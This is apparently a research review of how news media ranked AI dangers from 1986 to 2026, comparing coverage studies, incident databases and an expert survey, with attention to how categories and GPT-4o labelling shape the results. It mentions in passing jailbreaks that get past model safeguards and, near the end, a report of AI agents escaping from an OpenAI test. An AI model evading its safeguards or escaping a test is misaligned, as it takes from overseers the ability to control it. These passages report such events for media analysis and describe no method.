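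The loss-of-control figure rests on only 231 mentions in three decades, fewer than eight a year. It also depends on how many workers had to mark a paragraph for it to count. To choose that number, Fast and Horvitz checked by hand every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as being about military uses of AI, and found that 81% were. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but lost 41% of the true cases, and requiring three lost 82%. They settled on one vote because rarer concerns would otherwise almost disappear. If loss of control had a similar error rate, about a fifth of its mentions were mistakes, though a constant error rate would not by itself produce a rising trend.

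Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise talk of losing control of AI. They ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar rise. The worry was therefore not limited to one newspaper's editors, but the comparison cannot show whether Reddit users got it from the news.

Later studies confirmed the growth in volume, including outside English-language media. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites Brantner and Saurwein's research on Austrian media, in which about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018 alone. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) found that the number of articles about AI in four outlets nearly quadrupled from 2010 to 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. Nguyen and Hekman thought the fall might be the end of a cycle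 of hype. Chuan and colleagues' data end in 2018, so they don't cover the decline.

### Which risks reporters described

Chuan and colleagues found at least one benefit in 52.9% of their articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. Even this small gap is doubtful, because when they sorted the same articles into those with risks only, benefits only, both and neither, their counts add up to 195 articles (49%) with a benefit and 188 (47%) with a risk. Both differences are within the margin of error.

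The mix of topics also affects the balance of coverage. Business and the economy was the main topic of 35% of the articles, and those articles were more likely than others to mention only benefits. If newspapers move AI stories to the business pages, a count will show more positive coverage even if reporters' views of the technology stay the same.

Reporters described misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical shortcomings more specifically than any of the benefits, but they were vague about threats to human existence, the "runaway train" and unforeseeable effects. Counting articles hides this difference, because a passing mention of extinction counts as much as an investigation of one company's hiring software.

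The share of articles that touched on ethics also rose within the period, from 8.1% in 2017 (about 10 of 123) to 26.8% in 2018 (about 38 of 142). The earliest years have too few articles for this kind of comparison, with only four in the 2009 sample.

Nguyen and Hekman used a computer to code articles from a longer period, January 2010 to May 2021. The 3,098 articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and two technology outlets, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. A program grouped them by vocabulary into 14 clusters, such as healthcare, weapons and labour automation. To find risks, the researchers built a dictionary of phrases associated with each one, such as "discrimination" for biased data and "fake news" for information disorder. Two people then coded 210 articles by hand. Agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

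About 55% of the articles contained a phrase for at least one of the four risks in the dictionary. Biased data appeared in 30% of all articles, surveillance in 24%, cybercrime and cyberwar in 20%, and information disorder in 9%. The risks clustered in stories about particular uses of AI. Bias was mentioned in 69% of articles on governance, compared with 11% of articles on the development of the technology. The number of governance articles rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Nguyen and Hekman suggested that reporters may not foresee a new technology's harms, or may find them too distant, until it becomes a product.

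A dictionary count detects words but not how the writer uses them, so an article that praises a company's privacy settings can count as a story about the risk of surveillance. Nguyen tried to make up for this in his later study of data risks by running a computer count on 5,423 articles about AI and "big data" and then reading 400 of them closely. He found that the risks clearly appeared in the coverage, but how much a reader could learn about them varied greatly with the style of reporting.

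Nguyen and Hekman also found that the tone of coverage became more critical over the decade, especially in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. They warned that both papers lean left by the standards of their countries, and that centre-right newspapers might frame AI differently. Allaham and colleagues found that coverage of nearly every type of AI risk varied between countries.

### ChatGPT and the turn towards danger

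Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023. The monthly number rose from 38 to 195. Roe and Perkins read the headlines without a preset codebook, noted patterns and refined these into six themes. This method can pick up new themes but gives other researchers no fixed rule to apply. Roe and Perkins named their own interpretation as a possible source of bias.

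The largest theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%), followed by headlines that only explained a product or an update (26%). Praise for what AI could do accounted for 13%, and reports of its failures and abuses for 11%. Danger was the largest or joint largest theme in most of the outlets. Roe and Perkins found no clear divide between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

The leading theme covers very different dangers, however. One of its headlines warned that AI put a quarter of jobs at risk, and another quoted Elon Musk on the danger of "annihilation". The 37% is therefore not the share of headlines about extinction. Headlines are also written to attract clicks and may be more alarming than the articles beneath them.

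Ryazanov and colleagues compared whole articles from the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. After removing duplicates and false hits, they had 5,846 articles with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it.

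Their method uses "semantic frames" in the linguist's sense, not Entman's. A semantic frame is a type of situation with set roles. For instance, the word "warning" evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. A program tagged the frames in every sentence, and the researchers picked out 19 related to danger, including warnings, weapons, theft and catastrophe. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

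Part of that rise could be because articles mentioned AI more often after the launch, 11.8 times on average against 8.8, and an article with more tagged sentences has more chances to contain a danger frame. But danger frames also grew from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, which article length cannot explain, and the share of one of them, the warning frame, tripled.

The program could not distinguish AI as a threat from AI as protection against one, so two annotators read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on more than three quarters of the sentences. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, and much of it from unexplained references to "AI risks", which roughly doubled. Mentions of artificial general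 intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9% of articles in both periods, so a growing share of stories about it did not drive the alarm that winter and spring.

The earlier and later articles come from different mixes of outlets, a weakness in the comparison that the researchers only partly address. Several sites had hardly covered AI before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from the first six months, and the five Indian sites published very little in that period. Some of the shift towards danger may therefore come from outlets new to the subject. The researchers also found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth in volume.

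Both studies stop at the end of May 2023, just after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, so they cover almost none of the reaction to it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes research comparing coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found more critical reporting than the common complaint about AI hype would predict, although journalists were clearly fascinated by systems like ChatGPT.

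### Counting harmful events instead of articles

Much of the evidence on coverage since 2023 comes from databases that count events. The largest uses a commercial service that scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. OpenAI's language models then sort the AI-related events. An event is an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm. An event covered by fifty newspapers counts once, so the monitor measures how many of these events reach the news, not how much attention each one gets.

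The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides these reports into 14 thematic clusters and tracks each one's share over time. Some clusters grew, others declined, and some came and went as attention moved among themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. A cluster's share can fall without the harm becoming rarer. If reports of deepfakes increase while reports of privacy violations hold steady, the share for privacy falls.

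*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a Fordham University study, covers 3,494 records from the monitor for January 2014 to October 2024. Incidents rose from 12 a month before ChatGPT to 95.9 a month afterwards. The abstract calls this a 4.6-fold increase, but the monthly rates give a factor of eight. The vocabulary of the records shifted from facial recognition and self-driving cars towards chatbots, "hallucination" and "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards.

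The Fordham researchers also tested how stable such clusters are by sorting the same records with four computer methods. Incidents with self-driving vehicles ended up together in 84–89% of cases with every method, but for facial recognition the overlap was only 66–68%. The size of a cluster, and so its apparent rise or fall, depends partly on how the software separates one cluster from another.

TIME reported that malicious use had grown most among AI incidents up to the end of 2025, increasing eightfold since 2022, mainly through scams and disinformation. Harms from people's interaction with chatbots, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", had also risen, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video had outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content-moderation software combined.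 The fall in misinformation is hard to interpret because a fake video made to deceive voters could be counted as either misinformation or malicious use.

The newest reports come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases themselves. For February to April 2026, the database reported that deepfake scams remained prominent and that incidents with AI agents formed a pronounced new cluster (AI Incident Database, 2026). Its editor Atherton (2026) counted 148 additions between May and July but warned against treating such batches as a trend. Some of the additions were older events that the editors had only just processed, and a concentration of cases from Kosovo came from a deliberate search.

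The OECD's monitor has the advantage of a consistent procedure, but only since November 2024, when the OECD replaced an older method. It is still relabelling earlier records. The entries also vary widely. In early December 2026 the monitor's public site, *AIM*, listed about 19,700 incidents and hazards. These included, as a hazard, a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and, as an incident, a romance scam against an 81-year-old man in Taiwan that bank staff and the police had stopped before he lost any money. Two entries on consecutive days covered warnings about Russian disinformation and AI by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and her name was misspelled in one of them.

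The OECD (2026) reported in a January talk at an AI conference in Singapore that the number of incidents in its monitor was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. By December, the OECD reported on the monitor's site that the share had fallen. These figures are compatible with the rise in danger framing that Ryazanov and colleagues found in 2023, because the two measures count different stories. An article about a new phone that mentions the risk of deepfakes contains a danger frame but reports no incident. Business and product news has probably also grown so fast since 2023 that incidents make up a smaller share of the total even as their number rises.

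For a reader of general news, the number of harmful events reported matters more than their share of AI coverage. Someone who reads only about AI may see roughly the same proportion of harmful events as before, but someone who reads whatever is on the front page will see far more of them.

### Why the figures do not form one series

The main percentages do not form a meaningful trend, because each team counted something different. Risks appear in 47.6% of articles up to 2018 and 55% up to 2021. The figure for danger is 37% in early 2023, or 44.8% in the larger sample.

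| Study | Period | What counted as danger | Result | Examples of harms with no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986–2016 | Any of seven concerns in a paragraph | Share with loss of control more than tripled | Bias, privacy, disinformation |
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | At least one risk in an article | 47.6% of articles | Disinformation, weapons |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | A dictionary phrase for one of four data risks | About 55% of articles | Loss of control, lost jobs |
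| Roe and Perkins | January–May 2023 | A headline that warns of "impending danger" | 37% of headlines | All specific harms |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022–May 2023 | At least one of 19 danger frames in an article | 37.7%, then 44.8% | Bias, lost jobs, privacy |

Comparisons within a single study are safer because its rules stay the same from year to year. They show that coverage of AI grew enormously, a finding that holds across different outlets, keywords and languages. They also show that danger took up a larger share of that coverage at several points before the summer of 2023. The evidence for this second finding is weaker because it comes mostly from English-language media, above all *The New York Times*. The OECD's later figures also suggest that reporting of actual incidents, at least, has grown more slowly than AI news as a whole.

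The studies cannot show which danger the press put first over the whole period. Bias ranked first in Nguyen and Hekman's study, but Fast and Horvitz had no category for it, so they could not have measured how often *The New York Times* covered it. In *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes a common framing model that separates frames specific to one technology, such as "human-like" for generative AI, from frames that several technologies share, such as "revolutionary". Researchers who adopted it could at least compare the shared frames across studies.

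The article counts in the table stop in May 2023, more than three years before Axios and ABC News put loss of control and extinction at the top of their lists, so the table cannot show whether other newsrooms made the same change.

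## How the choice of categories changes the ranking

Two studies by the same three researchers extend the count of news coverage to October 2024, using almost the same method but different categories of danger. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 27 countries and ranks environmental damage last, in fewer than 2% of the articles that described a harm. Their study of six countries uses the MIT domains, and the leading domain in American news was socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 37.3%. The two results are compatible because the environment has its own category in the first study but shares one with lost jobs and inequality in the second.

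### How the researchers turned articles into rankings

Both studies use GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world. The researchers searched it for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of about 40 phrases, such as "facial recognition", "deepfake" and "ChatGPT". This catches stories that a search for "artificial intelligence" alone would miss, but phrases on the list such as "virtual reality" and "weapons system" also bring in stories that may not involve AI.

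They kept only outlets on a list of national news sources, to exclude company blogs and press-release sites. For the 27-country study, they also required a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a left–right scale. A program then tried to download the articles, but most attempts failed because the article had disappeared or was behind a paywall.

From there GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, did most of the reading, in three passes:

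1. It judged whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad.
2. It summarised every negative effect in those articles, in one sentence each. When the researchers checked 50 articles from the six-country study, they were satisfied with the summaries of 48.
3. It gave each summary exactly one category.

| Stage | 27 countries | Six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Links found | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
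| Links left after filtering the outlets | 163,314 | 178,172 |
| Articles downloaded | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles with any effect of AI | 32,439 | 20,935 |
| Articles with a negative effect | 16,312 | 12,385 |
| Separate harms | 47,731 | 36,793 |

The percentages in both studies are shares of the articles that describe a negative effect of AI, not of all news about AI. An article that describes several harms can count under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100% (about 152% for American news in the six-country study). An article counts only once under each heading, so if headings are merged, the combined share is between the largest of their shares and their sum.

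### The same dangers on two lists

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) classifies 314 risks drawn from government rules and company policies under four broad headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The 27-country study started its list from this classification. Two of the study's researchers coded 1,060 of the harms by hand and found many that the classification did not cover, so they added 16 categories. Some fit under the existing headings, but environmental risks and existential risks did not, so each became its own heading alongside much broader ones. "Societal risks", for example, covers lost jobs, unstable financial markets, fraud, election propaganda, abuse of AI by governments and damage to journalism.

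The table shows where five dangers fall on the two lists, with the share of articles for the whole heading.

| Danger | 27-country study | Six-country study, American articles |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | On its own: 1.86%, last of six | With jobs, inequality and concentrated power: 37.3%, first of seven |
| Human extinction | On its own: 7.24%, fifth of six | With malfunctions and unreliable systems: 20.0%, fourth of seven |
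| Lost jobs | With fraud and propaganda: 50.6%, first of six | With the environment: 37.3%, first of seven |
| Cyberattacks | With privacy and bias: 32.9%, second of six | With fraud and propaganda: 31.1%, second of seven |
| Overreliance on AI | With mental health and lost creativity: 14.2%, third of six | With loss of human agency: 9.2%, last of seven |

The six-country study does not break the domains down, so we don't know how much of the 37.3% concerns the environment. If environmental stories were as rare in American news as across the 27 countries, only about one article in twenty under that heading would mention the environment. A campaigner could cite the 27-country study to argue that the press ignores AI's environmental harms, or the six-country study to argue that it covers them more than any other danger.

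Extinction also looks more prominent because of how it is grouped. The MIT scheme puts it in the same domain as AI that performs unreliably and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Treating the 20.0% as a measure of extinction coverage would overstate that coverage about threefold, because only 6.7% of North American articles in the 27-country study mentioned an existential risk.

This comparison illustrates the effect of the categories but does not isolate it, because the samples only partly overlap in countries and outlets, and the one-label rule can put the same story in different categories. Figures from within the 27-country study are better evidence because they all come from the same articles. Legal and rights-related risks came second at 32.9%, mostly through privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%). If the study had listed those two separately, both would have ranked below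 cognitive risks (overreliance, mental health and lost creativity), at 14.2%. Splitting societal risks in the same way would have produced economic harm (25.3%), deception (18.5%) and several smaller categories.

Statistics on causes of death show the same effect more clearly, since the records give each death a single underlying cause. *Dashboard With Bump Charts to Visualize the Changes in the Rankings* (Tai, Chi and colleagues, 2023) sorts American deaths from 1999 to 2021 by two official lists. The American list has one category for heart disease and one for cancer, which ranked first and second every year. The World Health Organization's list divides them into narrower diseases, and on that list COVID-19 ranked first in 2021. Among women, dementia ranked first from 2014 to 2020, while the narrower American category of Alzheimer disease never rose above fourth.

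Splitting a category can also remove a danger from the top of a ranking. In European data, accidents as a group were among the five leading causes of death, but no single kind of accident reached the top ten, according to *Burden of suicide presented as one of the leading causes of death*.

Both lists of deaths are valid, and Tai and colleagues recommended using both, but they pointed out that the diseases within a broad category may need different prevention. The same reasoning favours narrower categories of AI danger when the purpose is to choose a remedy. Retraining workers does not reduce the electricity that data centres use, so a high score for a category that combines job losses with electricity use gives a legislator little idea of what to do.

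### Harms that the model labelled badly

Narrow headings have a cost, however, because a model finds them harder to apply. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's labels with their own. Precision is the share of the model's labels in a category that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

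The F1 score combines precision and recall. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low whenever either one is low. In the hand-coded sample of the 27-country study, the researchers found 22 harms that concerned the concentration of power. GPT-4o identified about six of them, a recall of 0.27. It used the label about 14 times in total, so its precision was 0.43 and its F1 score was 0.33.

The average F1 score across all categories was 0.60. The researchers therefore kept only the categories in which GPT-4o had a recall of at least 0.7. Six of the twelve met that standard, and the researchers dropped the other six: system and operational risks, AI governance, inaccurate information, usability, ethical risks and concentrated power.

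Those six headings contain 15,449 harms, almost a third of the total. If the published list had included them, system and operational risks, such as security flaws, malfunctions and unsafe medical or military uses, would have ranked third by number of harms. Existential risk would have fallen from fifth to ninth of twelve. The headings are missing because the model was bad at recognising those subjects, but a reader who sees only the six published percentages might conclude that newspapers have little interest in AI that breaks down or in the power of large technology companies.

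The environment's last place is also uncertain, because the data don't show whether the press covered it less than power. In GPT-4o's full count, there were fewer harms about power (466) than about the environment (560). But the model missed most of the power cases in the test, and the researchers' own sample had 22 harms about power and 18 about the environment.

A model with high recall can still overstate a category's share, because it can find most of the true cases by using a label too often. The researchers put 299 of the harms in the sample under societal risks. Based on its precision and recall for that heading, GPT-4o put about 355 there, roughly a fifth too many. The researchers also judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no harm from AI. GPT-4o identified only about five of these and spread the rest across the other headings.

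The researchers judged that GPT-4o had put 14.6% of the sample in a plainly wrong category, and that most of its other disagreements with their labels were defensible. But even a defensible disagreement puts an article in a different category, which can change the ranking.

In the six-country study, the average F1 score was 0.90, based on 300 harms. This was higher than the 0.60 in the other study because the model had only seven broad domains to choose from, so it could ignore distinctions that would have counted as errors there. Its best score, 1.00, was for AI system safety, failures and limitations, a domain in which it did not have to separate human extinction from a software fault. Merging categories made the labels more reliable, but it made the ranking less informative because harms this different were counted together.

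The prompts printed in both papers give "existential threats" a definition about unequal access to AI, apparently copied from the ethics category. GPT-4o still found 95% of the existential risks that the researchers had marked, so it may have relied on the category's name, or the mistake may be only in the printed version. The prompt in the six-country paper also lists the other study's 32 labels instead of the MIT domains. Anyone who repeated the work from the printed text would get a different classification.

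Other research suggests how much these errors could matter. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as labellers, reports that a model with a slightly lower F1 score can be the better choice if it keeps the proportions of the categories right. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when people graded the essays. Each of the news studies used only one model, so they cannot show how much the rankings would change with another.

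Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models, including versions of GPT-4o, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published research. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. Stronger models did better, but even the best led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The labels led researchers to miss real differences more often than to find false ones, and the risk of error was greatest for differences that were barely statistically significant. By this standard, large gaps between groups of news outlets are fairly reliable, but small ones are doubtful.

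### One label for opposite worries

The six-country study also compares American outlets by political leaning, again using Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. The domain for malicious actors and misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones, the two highest shares. Even correct labels can mislead here, because the result looks like a point of agreement on which both sides might support the same law.

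The examples that Allaham and colleagues quote suggest that right-leaning and left-leaning outlets had different political fears about AI. Right-leaning outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to censor conservatives or promote left-wing news sources. Left-leaning outlets worried that people would use it to spread far-right propaganda and conspiracy theories about voter fraud. A rule requiring AI companies to filter extremist content might please readers of left-leaning outlets but confirm the fears of readers of right-leaning ones.

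The same happens with discrimination and toxicity, which appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning and 24.9% of left-leaning articles. On the right, the stories included Google's Gemini portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, and content filters that flagged negative comments about women more readily than those about men. On the left, they included mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a heavily pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both groups of outlets described unequal treatment but disagreed about who suffers it. Comparing only the percentages would suggest that the right cares more about what most researchers call algorithmic bias.

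Under AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The 27-country study, which has a separate category for existential risk, partly supports this pattern. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Environmental risk was more common in left-leaning outlets, at 2.4% of articles compared with 0.7% in right-leaning ones.

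In one case, the choice of categories reverses the apparent difference between left- and right-leaning outlets. In the six-country study, right-leaning American outlets had the lowest share for socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 25.7% compared with 36.7% for left-leaning ones. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets in North America had the highest share for societal risks, at 58.8%. Despite the similar name, the societal risks category also covers deception, political propaganda, abuse by governments and harm to the media. Complaints about left-wing bias in AI can count there, while they fall under other domains in the MIT scheme. Articles in right-leaning outlets probably differ much less between the two studies than the categories do.

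The right-leaning group is also small, with 5.8% of the American articles, or roughly 460. More than nine in ten of those came from five websites, led by Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. NewsBusters exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, so its prominence alone would raise the number of complaints about politically slanted AI. The rating website classes Fox Business, *Forbes* and *Fortune* as right-centre, and these three business outlets dominate that group, which had the highest share for socioeconomic and environmental harm, 40.2%. A study that used only two groups, left and right, would have combined the right-leaning and right-centre outlets and blended their opposite patterns.

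### Differences between countries

Countries differed on six of the seven domains, all except privacy and security. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. The share for misuse was highest in Australia (38.6%) and Britain (38.0%) and lowest in the United States (31.1%). The share for discrimination and toxicity was lowest in India (15.5%) and highest in Israel (25.9%).

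Socioeconomic harm ranks first in the whole sample because of the United States, which supplied 64.5% of the articles. Misuse came first in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. If each country counted equally, misuse would lead overall by less than half a percentage point. How countries are weighted can therefore change the ranking even when the categories stay the same.

Allaham and colleagues suggest that the South African figure may reflect the importance of social justice there. But the country's sample has only 206 articles, 148 of them from a single outlet, the *Daily Maverick*. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles. The gap between the two countries is too large to be chance, but it could be a difference between two newsrooms. The differences between countries on misinformation and on human-computer interaction only just reached statistical significance. Baumann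 and colleagues found that labels from language models are least trustworthy for results near that threshold.

In the 27-country study, societal risks ranked first and legal and rights-related risks second in all six regions. The researchers wondered whether the influence of technology companies or shared ideas of what makes news had made English-language coverage uniform. Another possible reason is that these were the two broadest categories that passed the accuracy test, since a category that covers enough subjects will rank first almost anywhere.

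Regions still differed somewhat. Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% in both, and least common in Africa. Content safety, which covers hate speech, sexual images and violent extremism, reached 15.6% in the Middle East, almost twice its share across the whole sample. Splitting a region by political leaning leaves very few articles in some groups. In Asia, for example, right-leaning outlets led on both environmental and existential risk, but this result is based on only 25 articles.

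### What the samples leave out

Both studies cover only English-language articles, which are a reasonable basis for describing the Australian press but a weak one for India or South Africa, where much of the public gets its news in other languages. The 27-country study covers Japan, Germany and Turkey only through their English-language outlets and includes no Latin American countries.

Paywalls removed a large part of the rest. The researchers could download 26% of the filtered links in the 27-country study and 17.5% in the six-country study. Some articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* got through, but the samples favour free websites. If paywalled newspapers cover regulation or labour more than free sites do, the rankings understate those subjects.

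*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), a later study, fills part of this gap by using the full archive of *The Wall Street Journal*, a paywalled newspaper, from 2016 to 2025. The share of the newspaper's articles that mentioned both AI and a word for risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen designed the measure to test whether news about particular AI risks affects share prices, not to rank dangers. But it uses the same seven MIT domains as the six-country study and fills them by a different method.

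A program sorted 7,787 articles into 18 topics based on which words tend to occur together. Shen read the leading articles in each topic and kept the 14 topics with enough material about harm from AI. The program then compared each topic's vocabulary with the MIT definitions and kept only the strongest matches. Three of the MIT domains received no weight: discrimination and toxicity, human-computer interaction, and AI system safety.

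Using the same list of categories, one method assigns 20.0% of American articles to AI system safety and another assigns none. The second method gives zero even though one article in the sample has the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Extinction was never the dominant theme of a topic, and this method counts a weak match as zero instead of a small number.

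The domain Shen labelled misinformation largely measured coverage of AI policy. All of its weight came from a single topic, and its highest points coincided with news about the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and technology companies' safety promises.

The studies by Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024 and Shen's in December 2025, so none of them covers the break-ins of 2026 or the warnings about extinction that followed. The ranking of such coverage would again depend on the list of categories. A story about the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test would belong under AI system safety in the MIT scheme, and would push that domain up. In the 27-country study it might count as a cyberattack, which that study puts under legal and rights-related risks, or as an existential risk. It might instead count as a system and operational risk, one of the six headings that the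 researchers dropped, in which case it would not appear in the ranking.

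## What coverage leaves out compared with expert rankings

Newspapers can't cover everything, so a low share of articles looks like neglect only when compared with another ranking of the same dangers. Few surveys have asked specialists to compare AI risks with one another. The most useful one here is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 24 subdomains of the MIT database and comes partly from the team that built the database. The survey questioned 272 experts in 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

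### How the experts ranked the risks

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can settle disputes that arise only because experts read a definition differently. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

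Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each was over the next five years if nobody added new safeguards. Substantial physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, severe meant up to a million deaths, and catastrophic meant more. The scale also covered money, rights, democracy and privacy, among other things, and experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A loss of more than $100 billion was therefore catastrophic even if nobody died.

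MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the points become a score:

Severity = 1 × p(negligible) + 2 × p(minor) + 3 × p(substantial) + 4 × p(severe) + 5 × p(catastrophic)

One expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, because biased systems were spreading through hiring, credit and healthcare without adequate safeguards. That gives a score of 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.3. Even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm would score only 3.0. A high score can therefore mean near-certain harm on a moderate scale, so "most severe" in the ranking does not necessarily mean "most likely to kill millions".

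Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first place at 3.49. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. Competitive dynamics are the pressures that lead companies and countries to race and release unsafe systems. Power centralization, in which control and wealth become concentrated among the owners of powerful AI, scored 3.47, and false information scored 3.44. These differences are too small for the order to mean much. The five risks differ more in their average probability of catastrophe, which was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralization, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information.

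Another question asked all the experts, whatever their specialism, to choose up to three risks that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6%. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have had 12.5%, so they had real preferences, but nearly three quarters of them did not choose the most popular risk.

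The experts' ranking also depends on its categories. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are closely related. If the survey had merged them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen the combined risk, and it might have ranked first.

### The press and the experts side by side

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues also uses the MIT domains, so its results can be compared with the experts' answers. The table pools the articles from all six countries, and the expert columns show where the risks in each domain ranked on the list of 24.

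| MIT domain | Share of articles | Experts: severity | Experts: top concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | Competitive dynamics joint 1st, power centralization 4th | Power centralization 2nd |
| Malicious actors | 33% | Weapons and cyberattacks joint 1st | Weapons and cyberattacks 1st, disinformation 3rd |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | None in the top five | None in the top five |
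| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Dangerous capabilities joint 1st | Dangerous capabilities joint 4th |
| Misinformation | 19% | False information 5th | Loss of shared reality joint 4th |
| Privacy and security | 15% | None in the top five | None in the top five |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Overreliance 20th | Overreliance 8th |

Misuse gets the second-largest share of press coverage and is the experts' most common concern, but a reader could have seen many articles about it without learning what worried the experts most. The experts' leading risk includes biological and nuclear weapons, while many of the American articles that Allaham and colleagues quote are about propaganda. In left-leaning outlets, they found very few articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

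Coverage may underplay power centralization, which the experts ranked high on both questions. The six-country study counts it together with lost jobs and the environment. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues gives no share for it, but about 2% of the harms in its hand-coded sample concerned it. Articles in that study described three harms on average, so if the sample is typical, at most about 6% of articles raised the subject, compared with 25.3% for economic harm.

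Some of this gap may come from the news studies' methods. The experts' definition includes the unfair distribution of benefits, which the news researchers could have coded as economic harm. Both news studies also counted only negative effects of AI, so a story about one company's growing hold on the chip market would be included only if the reporter presented it as a problem. Power probably got less attention than the experts would have given it, but nobody has measured how much less.

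Environmental harm gets little coverage relative to how likely experts think a catastrophe is. Experts put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm by 2030 at 17%, according to PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade. They put it at 12% if companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, and no risk scored higher in that scenario. The environment appeared in fewer than 2% of articles in the 27-country study. However, it was not among the experts' five most common concerns, and only 34 of them rated its severity, the fewest for any risk. Coverage of competitive dynamics can't be compared with the expert rankings because neither news study published a share for it.

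The press gave discrimination and privacy more space than the experts' top fives would suggest. This does not show that the coverage was excessive, because one expert thought serious discrimination almost certain, and that expert's answer scored 3.3, not far below the leading scores.

### When the question changes

Overreliance on AI belongs to the domain with the least coverage. That fits the expert panel's severity ranking, where it came 20th of 24, but not the panel's choice of top concerns, where it came eighth.

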